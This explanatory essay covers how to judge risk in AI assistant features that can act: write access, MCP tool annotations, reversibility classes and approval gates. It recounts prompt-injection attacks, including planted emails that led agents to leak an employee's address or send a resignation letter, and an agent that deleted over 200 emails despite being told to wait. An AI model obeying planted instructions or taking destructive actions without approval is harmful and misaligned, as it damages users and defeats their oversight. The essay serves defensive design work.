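# Irreversible and Consequential Actions as a Test of Risk in AI Assistant Features

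## Assistants that act, and the documents that describe their risks

An AI assistant is a product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, in which a language model responds to a person's requests. At first, assistants responded only with text. They can now also send email, edit files, place orders and change records in other companies' systems. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 30 widely used products of this newer kind. They note that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on what it wrote, while an assistant that acts can cause harm directly.

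Developers therefore need a way to tell the riskier features from the harmless ones. One possible test is whether a feature makes possible a *consequential action*, meaning one that would do serious harm if wrong, is hard to undo, or both. A cruder test is whether the feature has *write access*, meaning permission to change the state of a system outside the conversation by sending, buying, editing or deleting something. *Read-only access* is permission to retrieve information without changing it. People merge the two tests because they often agree, but they can give different results for something as ordinary as an email draft.

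### One request at three levels of access

If a user types "sort out my inbox", the result depends heavily on what the assistant has permission to do. Claude's Gmail connection went from reading email to sending it in under a year.

In late 2025, Anthropic's Gmail integration could search and read messages but not create or modify them, according to the company's help article *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*. An assistant with that access can report, for example, that most of the messages are newsletters and that the landlord wants a reply by Friday. If the report is wrong or leaves out the landlord, a user who trusts it could miss the deadline, but the inbox would be unchanged.

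Even an assistant with read-only access can leak information. In 2025 outside security researchers showed OpenAI an attack on ChatGPT that began with an ordinary-looking email about a company restructuring. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes the text, which directed the assistant to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and submit them to a supposed compliance system. The user had asked only for research on the day's emails, and the attack worked half the time in testing. An assistant that can open web links can send information out through them, even without permission to send email.

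By July 2026 Claude could also save drafts. Dash (2026), writing for a company that sold a rival connection, complained in *How to Send and Manage Gmail Emails from Claude* that it still could not send or delete emails. A user who asked for a tidy inbox would find replies in the drafts folder. A draft could misstate a fact, accept an invitation the user meant to decline, or have the wrong name in the address line, but it would reach nobody until the user pressed send. The safeguard was therefore the user's own reading, which is much less reliable for forty drafts than for three.

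Claude gained the ability to send email in August 2026; 9to5Google had described its absence until then as "a notable omission". According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude by default asks for approval before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. If the user has chosen Auto mode, Claude can act without approval unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. A mistaken reply could then reach its recipient before the user has seen it.

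Deletion can go wrong without an outsider's involvement. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. It had performed well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her main one. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

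Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, says the instructions that had worked in the trial failed because the inbox was too large. He also mentions "compaction", which shortens earlier parts of a long conversation so that the whole fits into the model's working memory. Whatever the exact mechanism, Yue's safeguard was a sentence in the conversation. The agent had permission to delete throughout, and no control outside the conversation stopped it.

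### Tools, connected apps and MCP

These stages differ in their list of tools. A *tool* is a function that the software around a model makes available to it. The model writes a request that names the function and fills in the inputs, such as a recipient and a message, and the software runs the function and returns the result. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the connection's page in the company's public directory, lists the tools by name. The model can read mail with `search_threads` and `get_message`, save a draft with `create_draft`, and send mail to other people with `reply`, `forward` and `send_message`. Anthropic could remove or restore the model's ability to send mail through this connection by removing or restoring the sending tools, without retraining the model or giving it a new name that would alert people to the change. An *assistant feature*, meaning a capability that a developer adds to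 an AI product, can therefore change what the product does without changing the model.

Users mostly encounter tools in bundles, which OpenAI calls *connected apps* and Anthropic calls "connectors". In OpenAI's version, the user links a service such as Google Drive or Slack, and ChatGPT can then fetch information from it and, with some apps, create or update things there. A plugin, in OpenAI's usage, packages one or more apps, reusable skills or both into a workflow. A new Gmail message can start some tasks without a request from the user, though the task pauses if an action needs approval. An app can also gain new actions after someone has connected it. OpenAI lets workplace administrators decide how to handle these new actions for some apps, but not all.

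Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared open-source standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools. A company that wants assistants to reach its service runs an MCP server, which offers a list of tools, and the assistant's software makes those tools available to the model. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products they studied supported MCP. The project's main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Claude's directory alone held more than 950 servers by then, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*.

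The maker of an assistant need not write the tools its model uses, and may know little about them. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, an application must get the user's explicit consent before it invokes any tool, and should treat a tool's description as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. The protocol cannot enforce these principles, but the July 2026 version lets a server pause in the middle of a call to ask the user a question. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before its tools act.

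Staufer and colleagues argue that safety-critical behaviour emerges from planning, tools, memory and policies, so assessing the model alone misses much of it. They also point out that ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's product for carrying out tasks on websites, uses a single chat window for both plain questions and autonomous action, so people may not anticipate which requests will have effects in the world.

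### Where the harm comes from

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an assistant that uses a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts the risks by which party is "misaligned": the user, the model or the website.

A misaligned user asks for something harmful. OpenAI's example is an order for regulated chemicals, but a user might also ask an assistant with access to an inbox to send a scam message to a thousand strangers. A misaligned model makes mistakes while carrying out a harmless request. OpenAI's examples range from a typo in a sent email to a large sum transferred to the wrong party, and in a trial without safeguards, Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient. A misaligned website contains material that makes the assistant act against its user, and an incoming email can do the same.

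Sorting the risks this way is useful because the remedies differ. A request for approval gives the user a chance to catch the assistant's mistakes. It does little to stop a user who wants the harm and will approve it, so OpenAI trained the model to refuse in those cases. Against a hostile page, approval works only if the user notices that the proposed action is not what they asked for. OpenAI describes its confirmations as "speed bumps" for attackers, which seems about right.

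Hostile pages and emails usually work by *prompt injection*, in which an assistant mistakes text planted in a web page, email or file for instructions. A model receives both the user's request and the material it is working on as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) likens the attack to phishing and gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer overnight emails, one of which leads it to send the user's bank statements to an attacker. In a demonstration from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a planted email contained instructions to resign. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks but considers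 prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

OpenAI explains that such an attack needs a way to influence the model and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. When an assistant reads an inbox, anyone who knows the address can send text to influence it. Each new write tool adds to the actions that text can trigger.

### System cards, addenda, release notes and help articles

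The documents in which developers describe their products vary widely in depth. The most substantial is the *system card*, which is published and describes the risks of a model or product, the safety tests and the safeguards. OpenAI's system card for Operator covers how the company trained the model, which harms it looked for, what it asked outside testers to try, and how the model scored on tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons. It also reports how often the safeguards worked on test cases and what problems remained.

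Staufer and colleagues found a dedicated system card for only four of the 30 products they examined: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer criticizes many developers for focusing on the underlying language model while disclosing little or nothing about the safety of the agent built on it.

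An *addendum* updates an existing card, most often for a new or revised model. In November 2026, for example, *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of such documents, included an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra. An addition can also cover a new way of using a model that is already out. In March 2025 OpenAI opened Operator's model to outside developers and added a section of about a page to the Operator card. Developers could now alter the model's standing instructions, run it outside a browser and use it on a larger scale. The section described the risk in each of these, summarized a round of adversarial testing aimed at the new risks and listed the extra safeguards.

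A *release note* contains much less detail. The entry for November 12, 2026 in Anthropic's *Release notes* announces Claude Meetings, a feature that puts Claude into a video call as a visible participant. It consists of a date, two sentences and a pointer to a help article, with no information about what Anthropic had tested.

A *help article* explains how to turn a feature on, what it can do, which settings govern it and what happens to the user's data. It can also include safety information. For example, Anthropic warns in a help article that the check in Auto mode can miss risky actions, which a user needs to know when deciding whether to turn that mode on. But the article doesn't include how often the check misses them or how anyone measured this, which a reader would expect from a system card.

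### Stopping to ask and having to publish

People use the idea of a consequential action to decide two things. The first is when an assistant must get the user's approval before it acts, an arrangement known as a *confirmation gate*. The settings described in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* apply different tests for this. Under "Allow read actions", ChatGPT reads without asking but asks before it makes changes, so the test is write access. Under "Allow low-risk actions", it approves low-risk actions itself, so the test is closer to severity. Under both settings, the decision is made separately for each action, when details such as the content of an email and its recipient are known.

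A *documentation trigger* is a rule stating which changes to a product require its developer to publish new or updated safety documentation. The developer would apply the rule to a whole feature, ideally before launch, knowing what the feature can do but not what any given user will do with it. The documentation is for researchers, customers and officials who would not see an approval prompt.

A test that suits one purpose may suit the other poorly. Few users would want to approve every label an assistant puts on an email, but an outsider might reasonably want to know how often a labelling feature wrongly removes labels in bulk. When OpenAI tested Operator without safeguards, it counted two such cases among the mistakes that were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. Auto mode presents the opposite problem. Switching it on gives Claude no new access to Gmail, since the sending tools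 were already there, so a trigger based only on new write access would not cover this kind of mode. Yet in auto mode Claude can send an email that it would by default have asked the user to approve.

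## Where read-only access ends and write access begins

An assistant has write access if it has permission to change state outside the conversation. State is whatever a system still holds once a request is over, such as the messages in a mailbox, the rows in a database or the guest list of a meeting. Writing a poem in the chat window changes nothing outside the conversation, but saving it to the user's Google Drive is a write. An assistant with permission to send email has write access even if it never sends any.

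OpenAI draws nearly the same line when it reviews plugins for ChatGPT. It tells developers to label a tool read-only if it only retrieves or lists data and changes nothing outside the conversation. Creating, updating, deleting, posting and sending all count as writing. *Build an MCP server*, an OpenAI guide for the same developers, is stricter and reserves the label for tools that *cannot* change state. The two rules differ for a tool that usually reads but could write with certain inputs, and the stricter rule is safer.

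Taken literally, both versions would classify few tools as read-only. Web servers and databases routinely log the requests they receive, so even looking something up can add a line to a file. A workable definition has to ignore log entries created by reading. This exception matters a great deal when an attacker owns the log.

### The four MCP annotations

A tool's name does not reliably indicate whether the tool has write access. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can therefore attach *annotations*, short labels that describe how a tool behaves, and the assistant's software can check them before deciding whether to ask the user for approval. Four annotations concern risk, and the protocol's schema, its formal list of data types, defines each one and gives it a default value.

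| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, where false means that it only adds things | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no additional effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open-ended set of outside entities, as a web search does | true |

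The destructive and idempotent annotations matter only for tools that can write. Renaming a meeting "Lunch" twice has the same effect as doing it once, so a renaming tool is idempotent. A tool that posts comments is not, because using it twice leaves two comments. This difference helps determine whether software can safely try again after a connection fails.

The defaults are deliberately cautious. If a developer attaches no annotations, the assistant's software should assume that the tool can write, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. A forgotten annotation should therefore lead to unnecessary approval requests rather than let an action skip approval. However, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged in a March blog post that many servers come without annotations and that assistants vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

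OpenAI's developer guide also uses "destructive" in a different sense, for outcomes that are irreversible or difficult to reverse. A tool that sends email only adds messages, so a developer who follows the protocol could reasonably mark it as non-destructive. But it is destructive by OpenAI's definition, because the sender usually can't take the message back.

A larger problem is that annotations can be false. A malicious server could mark a tool read-only and use it to delete the user's files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, therefore bars software from trusting annotations or tool descriptions unless it trusts the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how anyone could use a flag they could not trust. The compromise was to call all the annotations hints and let each assistant's developer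 decide how much weight to give them.

A warning from an untrusted source is still of some use, because heeding a false one causes at worst a needless interruption. A read-only label, however, mainly lets the software skip a request for approval, which is safe only if the label is true. According to Model Context Protocol, most assistants trust a server simply because someone installed it, so the decision to trust a label may rest with a user who has never heard of annotations.

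### Unmarked tools in ChatGPT's developer mode

ChatGPT's developer mode, meant for people who build and test their own connections, supports both read and write tools from MCP servers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, any tool without the read-only hint counts as a write tool, and write actions require confirmation by default. The user can have ChatGPT remember an approval for a particular tool, but only for the rest of that conversation.

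This rule can make harmless tools look risky. In *Quick Fix*, a developer reports that ChatGPT listed all of the tools they had connected as write tools, even though the tools only fetched data from the blogging site dev.to. Adding the read-only and open-world hints fixed the problem without changing how the tools worked, which shows how much the classification depends on what the developer declares.

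The reverse mistake, marking a tool that deletes data as read-only, is more dangerous. ChatGPT respects the read-only hint in developer mode, so the tool could run without the default confirmation. OpenAI calls the mode "powerful but dangerous" and warns of malicious servers that try to steal information. Plugins for public release are reviewed, and wrong or missing labels are a common cause of rejection, so their labels are more reliable than those on an arbitrary server.

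### Drafts, carts and invitations

When Claude saves a reply in Gmail's drafts folder, it writes to the mailbox, so the definition clearly covers it, just as it covers sending an email. The open-world annotation can separate the two, because a drafting tool can stay within a private mailbox while a sending tool reaches people outside it.

Adding an item to an online shopping cart is also a write. The MCP specification uses a cart as an example of state, in which one tool creates a basket, another adds an item, and the server stores the contents between calls. Adding the item doesn't buy it, and the change may not last. The specification gives the example of a basket that expires after 24 hours of inactivity.

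Developers run into trouble over temporary changes of this kind. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer tries to work out why a plugin failed review. The likely cause was a tool that created a session on the developer's own server, which regularly cleared such sessions. The developer had marked the tool read-only and planned to relabel it as a write tool. That seems right, since the session exists outside the conversation and later actions depend on it. Temporary changes can also affect other people. When a ticket site holds seats in one customer's cart, nobody else can buy them.

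A tool that creates calendar events adds an entry to the user's calendar and, if the event has guests, may also email them all. Without guests, it affects only the user. An annotation applies to the tool, not to each call, so it cannot distinguish a reminder to buy milk from an invitation to 200 customers.

Even a more detailed scheme can leave it unclear how to classify a calendar invitation. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for how far someone can undo an agent's action. Intentionally sending content to outsiders belongs in the highest class, even if the sender can later delete the message. A change that only causes incidental notifications is rated by whether someone can undo the change itself. An invitation could fit either description, because the calendar sends the email automatically but people usually add guests in order to tell them about the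 event. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification may choose a higher class.

### Queries that begin with SELECT

Many databases accept commands in a language called SQL. A command beginning with `SELECT` retrieves data, but it can also call a function stored in the database that changes data. For example, `SELECT archive_old_orders()` could move or delete thousands of rows, depending on the function's code. Software that checked only the first word would allow this command, as would software that blocked commands containing words such as `DELETE`.

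Waghmare and Sufi conclude that an opening `SELECT` is not enough to show that a query only reads. They recommend that software treat only specific, narrow forms of query as safe and handle everything else with caution. They ran three simple queries on a disposable database and the stored rows did not change, but they do not take this as proof that arbitrary SQL is safe.

A firmer safeguard is to give the assistant a database account without permission to change data. Even this can fail if a function runs with its owner's permissions instead of the caller's.

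A tool that accepts any query should carry a write label, because it can write. But then even its harmless lookups will trigger requests for approval. OpenAI's *Define tools* advises developers to split up operations that have different permissions, risks or confirmation requirements. A database company could do this by offering one tool for a few fixed lookups and another for arbitrary SQL, so that only the second needs the label.

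### Web addresses that carry private data

Opening a web page can leak information. An assistant sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and the address can include extra text such as a search term. If a prompt injection leads the assistant to open an address on the attacker's server that ends with the user's account balance, the attacker can read the balance in the server's log.

The working definition excludes such logs, so opening the page counts as a read. Removing the exception would not help much, because every visit to a web page would then count as a write. The harm comes from disclosure, which the distinction between reading and writing does not cover.

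The open-world annotation is more relevant, since a web search tool can be both read-only and open-world. But the danger often comes from a combination of tools. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An assistant that can search a user's email and open web pages has all three. Both tools could correctly be labeled read-only, but the labels wouldn't show what the tools make possible together. Model Context Protocol similarly describes `search_emails` as neither safe nor dangerous on its own.

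Waghmare and Sufi tested how much a simple read/write rule would miss. They took recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two existing sets of test tasks and calculated where different rules would have required approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The read/write rule would have required approval before 18 of those actions. The other 11 all depended on treating web page visits as a way for data to leak.

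They also tried a rule based on the agent's earlier actions. Once the agent had read data, any call that could send information out required approval, unless the destination was on an approved list. This rule covered all 29 attacks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required 1,904 approvals, nine more than the read/write rule. The result suggests that a developer could close much of this gap without many more interruptions, but the sample is small and the model is old. No users were there to answer the requests, so the result does not show how many attacks the rule would prevent.

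### ChatGPT agent's restricted terminal

OpenAI faced several of these problems when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The product included a terminal, a text interface where the agent could run code. Code can send almost any kind of request over the internet, so with an unrestricted terminal the agent could have posted, ordered or deleted things on any site that accepted its requests.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the terminal could make only GET requests over the network at launch, and only to download images or certain datasets, such as commonly used government ones, with associated information. GET is the web's standard method for requesting a copy of something. Software generally uses other methods, such as POST, to submit a form or place an order.

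These limits approximate read-only access. By convention, a GET request should not change anything important, but a site's owner can still build a link that cancels a subscription when someone opens it. Allowing only GET requests would also not keep private data out of web addresses. Restricting the downloads helps with both problems, particularly for datasets from official sources. Image downloads are riskier, because an image's address can carry private data as easily as a page's address. OpenAI also used automated monitors and filters, and said it might revisit the restrictions.

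The restrictions applied only to the terminal. ChatGPT agent also had a visual browser, in which it could fill in forms and make purchases. OpenAI tested the model with attacks that tried to make it fetch sensitive information and leak it through that browser. Without the product's other protections, the model resisted 67% of the attacks.

### How many published tools can act

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, has tried to measure how common action tools are. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers, collected from November 2024 to February 2026 on GitHub and Smithery, where developers publish such servers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools using categories from NIST, the US standards agency. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools plan or analyse, and action tools directly change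 something outside the AI system.

About 51% of the published tools were for perception, 13% for reasoning and 36% for action. Because a server usually bundles several tools, a larger share of servers, 58% (11,174), had at least one action tool. The count by server may be more relevant for a documentation trigger, since users tend to connect a whole service at once.

Stein found that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, gives the starting figure as 24%, but the trend is the same. Among tools from registered companies, the share of action tools rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that can operate a browser or a whole computer.

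The sorting seems reliable enough for broad comparisons, because human checkers with advanced degrees in machine learning agreed with the model on 81% of the tools they labelled. But the categories do not match read and write access exactly. A tool that runs code counts as action even if the code only does a calculation, and one that manages an agent's memory counts as reasoning even if it stores something.

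The download figures warrant more caution. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A developer who installs a browser server just to take screenshots adds to the count for its clicking and typing tools. The records also leave out many servers that need no download, including ready-made connections inside products such as Claude. A few popular servers have a large effect on the figures, with 13 servers accounting for 79% of all downloads on one of the two registries. The 65% is therefore evidence of what developers were installing, not of the share of actual tool calls that changed something.

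A much smaller collection gives a similar figure for published tools. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools from 20 servers and put 333 (62%) in the lowest class, where their scheme places tools with a trusted read-only label. The other 38% are in higher classes. Their ratings are AI-assisted drafts, and the two samples differ, so the close match may be partly luck.

### What a read/write test can decide

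The test's main advantage is that it takes little effort to apply. Before launch, a reviewer can check whether each tool can change anything, without having to predict how users will behave or how bad a mistake would be. Most tools need only this check, but some need a closer look, as the database example shows.

Developers can also enforce the distinction by withholding tools that have write access. The Model Context Protocol lets a server list only the tools that a user's authorization covers. GitHub offers a read-only mode, and Model Context Protocol reports that about 17% of users had turned it on by March 2026.

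The test is too broad to measure risk because it puts a saved draft in the same category as a bank transfer. Most of the action tools in Stein's collection supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, but the number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The other annotations do not reliably separate riskier writes from safer ones either. Ratings that Waghmare and Sufi derived from annotations differed from their own draft ratings of reversibility for about a quarter of the tools they could compare.

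The test is also too narrow, because a read-only tool can leak private information. A reviewer could also check whether a tool can send information to a place that outsiders control. The open-world label nearly covers this, but OpenAI lets developers set it to false for a tool that works only within a private account, even an inbox that strangers can write to. If a developer then lets the assistant open web pages, the assistant can leak the inbox's contents without gaining a write tool.

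## What it takes for an action to be reversible

Saving an email draft and making a bank transfer are both writes, but a user can undo the first by deleting the draft. Whether anyone can undo an action depends heavily on circumstances, such as whether a copy exists and who has already seen the result, so adding something is not always safer than deleting something.

Waghmare and Sufi, who proposed the five-level scale for how far someone can undo an agent's action, set three conditions for restoring a prior state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, either in a version history the actor can open or in a copy made before the action. The actor must already have the authority to write it back without help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An action is therefore *reversible* if the person or agent that took it can restore the prior state before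 outsiders have seen or acted on the change.

Meeting only some of these conditions does not make an action reversible. An audit log may hold every old value in a customer database, but the log is little use to an assistant that lacks permission to restore them. An assistant that puts the wrong price on a public web page may have the old price and permission to restore it, but a customer may already have ordered at the wrong price.

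The same action can also be reversible for one actor and not for another. If an assistant deletes a folder that only the IT department can restore from last night's backup, the company can get the folder back, but the assistant can't. Waghmare and Sufi would call this deletion hard to recover. Their classes assume that a tool does what the agent requested, so they leave out the risk that the tool malfunctions.

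### The same deletion with and without a backup

Suppose a user and a colleague share a file containing the plan for a company dinner. The user asks an assistant to shorten the plan, and the assistant wrongly deletes the paragraph about food allergies.

Deleting part of a file is reversible if the software saved a copy before the edit and nobody has opened the file since, because the assistant can then restore the file exactly as it was.

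Without a copy or a version history, the same deletion fails the first condition. The assistant may be able to retype the paragraph if it is still in the conversation, but that is partly luck, because the assistant may have read only part of the file, or the software may since have shortened the conversation to save space.

Now suppose a copy exists, but the colleague adds a new venue to another paragraph before anyone notices the mistake. Restoring the whole copy would bring back the allergy information but delete the venue. The software needs to compare the saved copy, the assistant's version and the current file, and put back only what the assistant removed. If the colleague has rewritten the same lines, a person may have to decide what the file should contain.

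The colleague might also have ordered the food based on the shortened plan, and restoring the paragraph would not correct that order. Waghmare and Sufi do not settle whether a colleague counts as an outside party, but for a shared file it seems safest to count anyone who might act on the change, other than the user.

### Restoration and compensation

When nobody can restore the prior state, a later action, called *compensation*, may still make up for the mistake. If a shop charges a customer twice, it can refund the second payment, but the customer may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime, and both the charge and the refund will stay on the bank statement.

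Database researchers have long drawn this distinction. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. This keeps the long transaction from holding on to a database's resources while shorter ones wait. If the sequence stops partway, the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done.

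Software developers still use this approach, partly because of the problem with the dinner plan. Microsoft's *Compensating transaction* warns that restoring a system to its original state can overwrite changes made by other instances of an application running at the same time. But a compensating transaction may itself fail and leave the system inconsistent, according to Microsoft's guidance on sagas. For example, a travel assistant could book a flight, find no hotel, and then fail to cancel the flight.

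Waghmare and Sufi count compensation as making an action reversible only if it leads to a result the user would accept, at a limited cost that can be known in advance. A refund button alone doesn't show that these conditions are met.

Few agents have much support for recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes correcting an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment or deletion. Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state does not reverse payments it has made since then. Rollback was the rarest capability in the systems the survey covered, and rollback of outside effects was rarer still.

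### The five reversibility classes

Reversibility is partly a matter of degree, as OpenAI recognized when it counted mistakes by Operator that were "to some degree" irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi divide the range into five classes and suggest a limit for each on what an agent may do alone.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because no outside state changes | Reading rows from a database | Act freely |
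| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Creating a database table that leaves a small trace when removed | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab that contains unsaved text | Ask every time |
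| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing a confidential file to a stranger | Never act autonomously |

An agent may still take an R4 action if the user explicitly authorizes it. R4 is the default for any tool the software does not recognize. A known tool's class is based on its broadest effect, but narrower rules can lower the class for particular inputs.

R3 covers actions that are difficult to recover from, but it also covers any change to access, credentials, availability or physical objects, even if it is easy to undo. For example, giving someone access to a folder may take one click to reverse, and the main reason for caution is what they could do before the access is removed. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines these two ideas.

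Of the 536 tools in their registry, 333 are in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that can have an effect, 57% are in the irreversible class (R4) and only 15% are in the restorable class (R1). Rating each tool by its broadest effect probably explains some of this imbalance. Even so, the registry provides little evidence that most write tools are easy to undo.

### Disagreements over the ratings

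Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance, so they compared it with two other sets of ratings. They derived the first set from the tools' MCP annotations. Tools labeled read-only became R0, and all other open-world tools became R4. The remaining tools, which were confined to a closed system, became R3 if labeled destructive and R1 if not. No combination of labels produces R2, because the annotations cannot express compensation.

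The annotations and the registry could be compared for 481 tools, and their ratings differed for 118. The annotations gave a higher class than the registry for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. If software required approval from R2 upward, using the annotations instead of the registry would change whether approval was required for 61 tools, adding a request for 41 and removing one for 20. Ten of those 20 tools had a read-only label, although the registry rates them irreversible.

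The second comparison suggests that the registry may be wrong in some of these cases. Sufi, who co-wrote the paper, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the registry for 75, were higher for 67 and lower for six. The check was not independent, because for 139 of the tools he approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI system. At least one of those ratings did not account for a search tool's ability to save its output to a file.

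The review and the registry agreed on about half of the tools overall, but agreement varied widely by class. They agreed on 58 of the 68 tools that the registry puts in R0 or R4, but on only 17 of the 80 in the three classes in between. Of the 31 tools the registry calls restorable, the review left one in that class and moved the rest higher.

Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might see a change and who can reverse it. A developer can find out both for a particular product, but someone rating a tool from its description often can't. R1 is the class that would let an agent make changes without asking, so a developer who relies on it should check how recovery works in the product.

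### How undoing a mistake can erase someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also carried out some of the recoveries on test files. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file after the software had saved a copy. They tried three ways of undoing the edit, on four versions of the file.

Restoring the whole copy worked every time if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. If someone had, it erased their edit every time, even if it was in a different paragraph. A more cautious method restored the copy only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit. It never erased later work, but whenever there was later work, it left the agent's mistake in place. The third method, a three-way merge, compared versions in the way the dinner plan requires. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when they were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when both affected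 the same line.

Many programmers use Git to record versions of their work. Each saved version is called a commit, and a common way to undo one is to move the project back by a single commit. This worked after an ordinary commit by the agent. But if a colleague had since added a commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the current history instead of the agent's. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so the work was not lost.

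The registry puts the Git commit tool in R1. But even with no colleague involved, the usual undo failed when the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work. It returned the files to their earlier state but did not restore the markers Git uses to show that a merge is in progress. A different procedure might restore the markers too, but having an undo command was not enough to justify the R1 label.

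In a database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact state before the agent acted, but also erased the row. A check that only compared the database with its starting state would have counted this as a complete success. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test should also check whether legitimate later work survives.

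The browser experiment shows how much recovery can depend on software that the assistant's developer does not control. The test involved typing text into a web form, closing the tab without submitting the form, and then reopening it. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. An editor that allowed formatting came back empty in all three browsers. When the page saved every change on the user's computer, the full text came back in all three. Assigning a single class to "close tab" would miss these differences.

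Waghmare and Sufi chose these small tests to probe particular claims, so the tests don't show how often recovery fails in ordinary use. The changes also happened one after another, which is easier to handle than two people, or a person and an agent, writing to a file at the same moment.

### Would reversibility classes reduce approval requests?

Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded agent runs showed that a read/write rule misses leaks through web visits, and it also tests the classes. They used 2,158 runs from two sets of test tasks: 1,046 from AgentDojo, which tests resistance to prompt injection, and 1,112 from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Attackers' instructions appeared in 949 runs and achieved their goal in 47. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of those 47 to a particular action.

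| Rule | Attack actions needing approval | Approvals in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |
| Reversibility classes, with web visits as possible leaks | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The last row is the *session guard*, which becomes stricter about outgoing calls once the agent has read data. It covers 11 extra attack actions, all from AgentDojo's tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, and only because it counts web visits as possible leaks. When web visits were treated as ordinary reads, the classes covered the same number of attack actions as the plain read/write rule and avoided only four of 1,895 approvals. In these tasks, the benefit came from watching for leaks, and grading writes by how easily someone could undo them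 made almost no difference.

Backups hardly helped either. Waghmare and Sufi simulated saving a copy of a private file before an agent added text to it, which would let the addition count as restorable. Only 15 of 59 such additions qualified, and only one of those was in a harmless run, so approvals in harmless runs fell from 1,904 to 1,903.

The choice of tasks is probably part of the explanation. Most of the harmless runs involved airline, shop or telephone customers, and a file backup cannot restore their bookings and orders. A coding assistant that works in a private folder with a version history might need far fewer approvals under the same scheme, but the replay did not include one.

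### POLAR's search for a way back

Another approach is to look for a way to undo an action before allowing it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents in customer service. A person first writes down how each tool's effects could be undone. When the agent proposes a change, the software uses these notes and the current records to try to assemble a sequence of actions that would reverse it.

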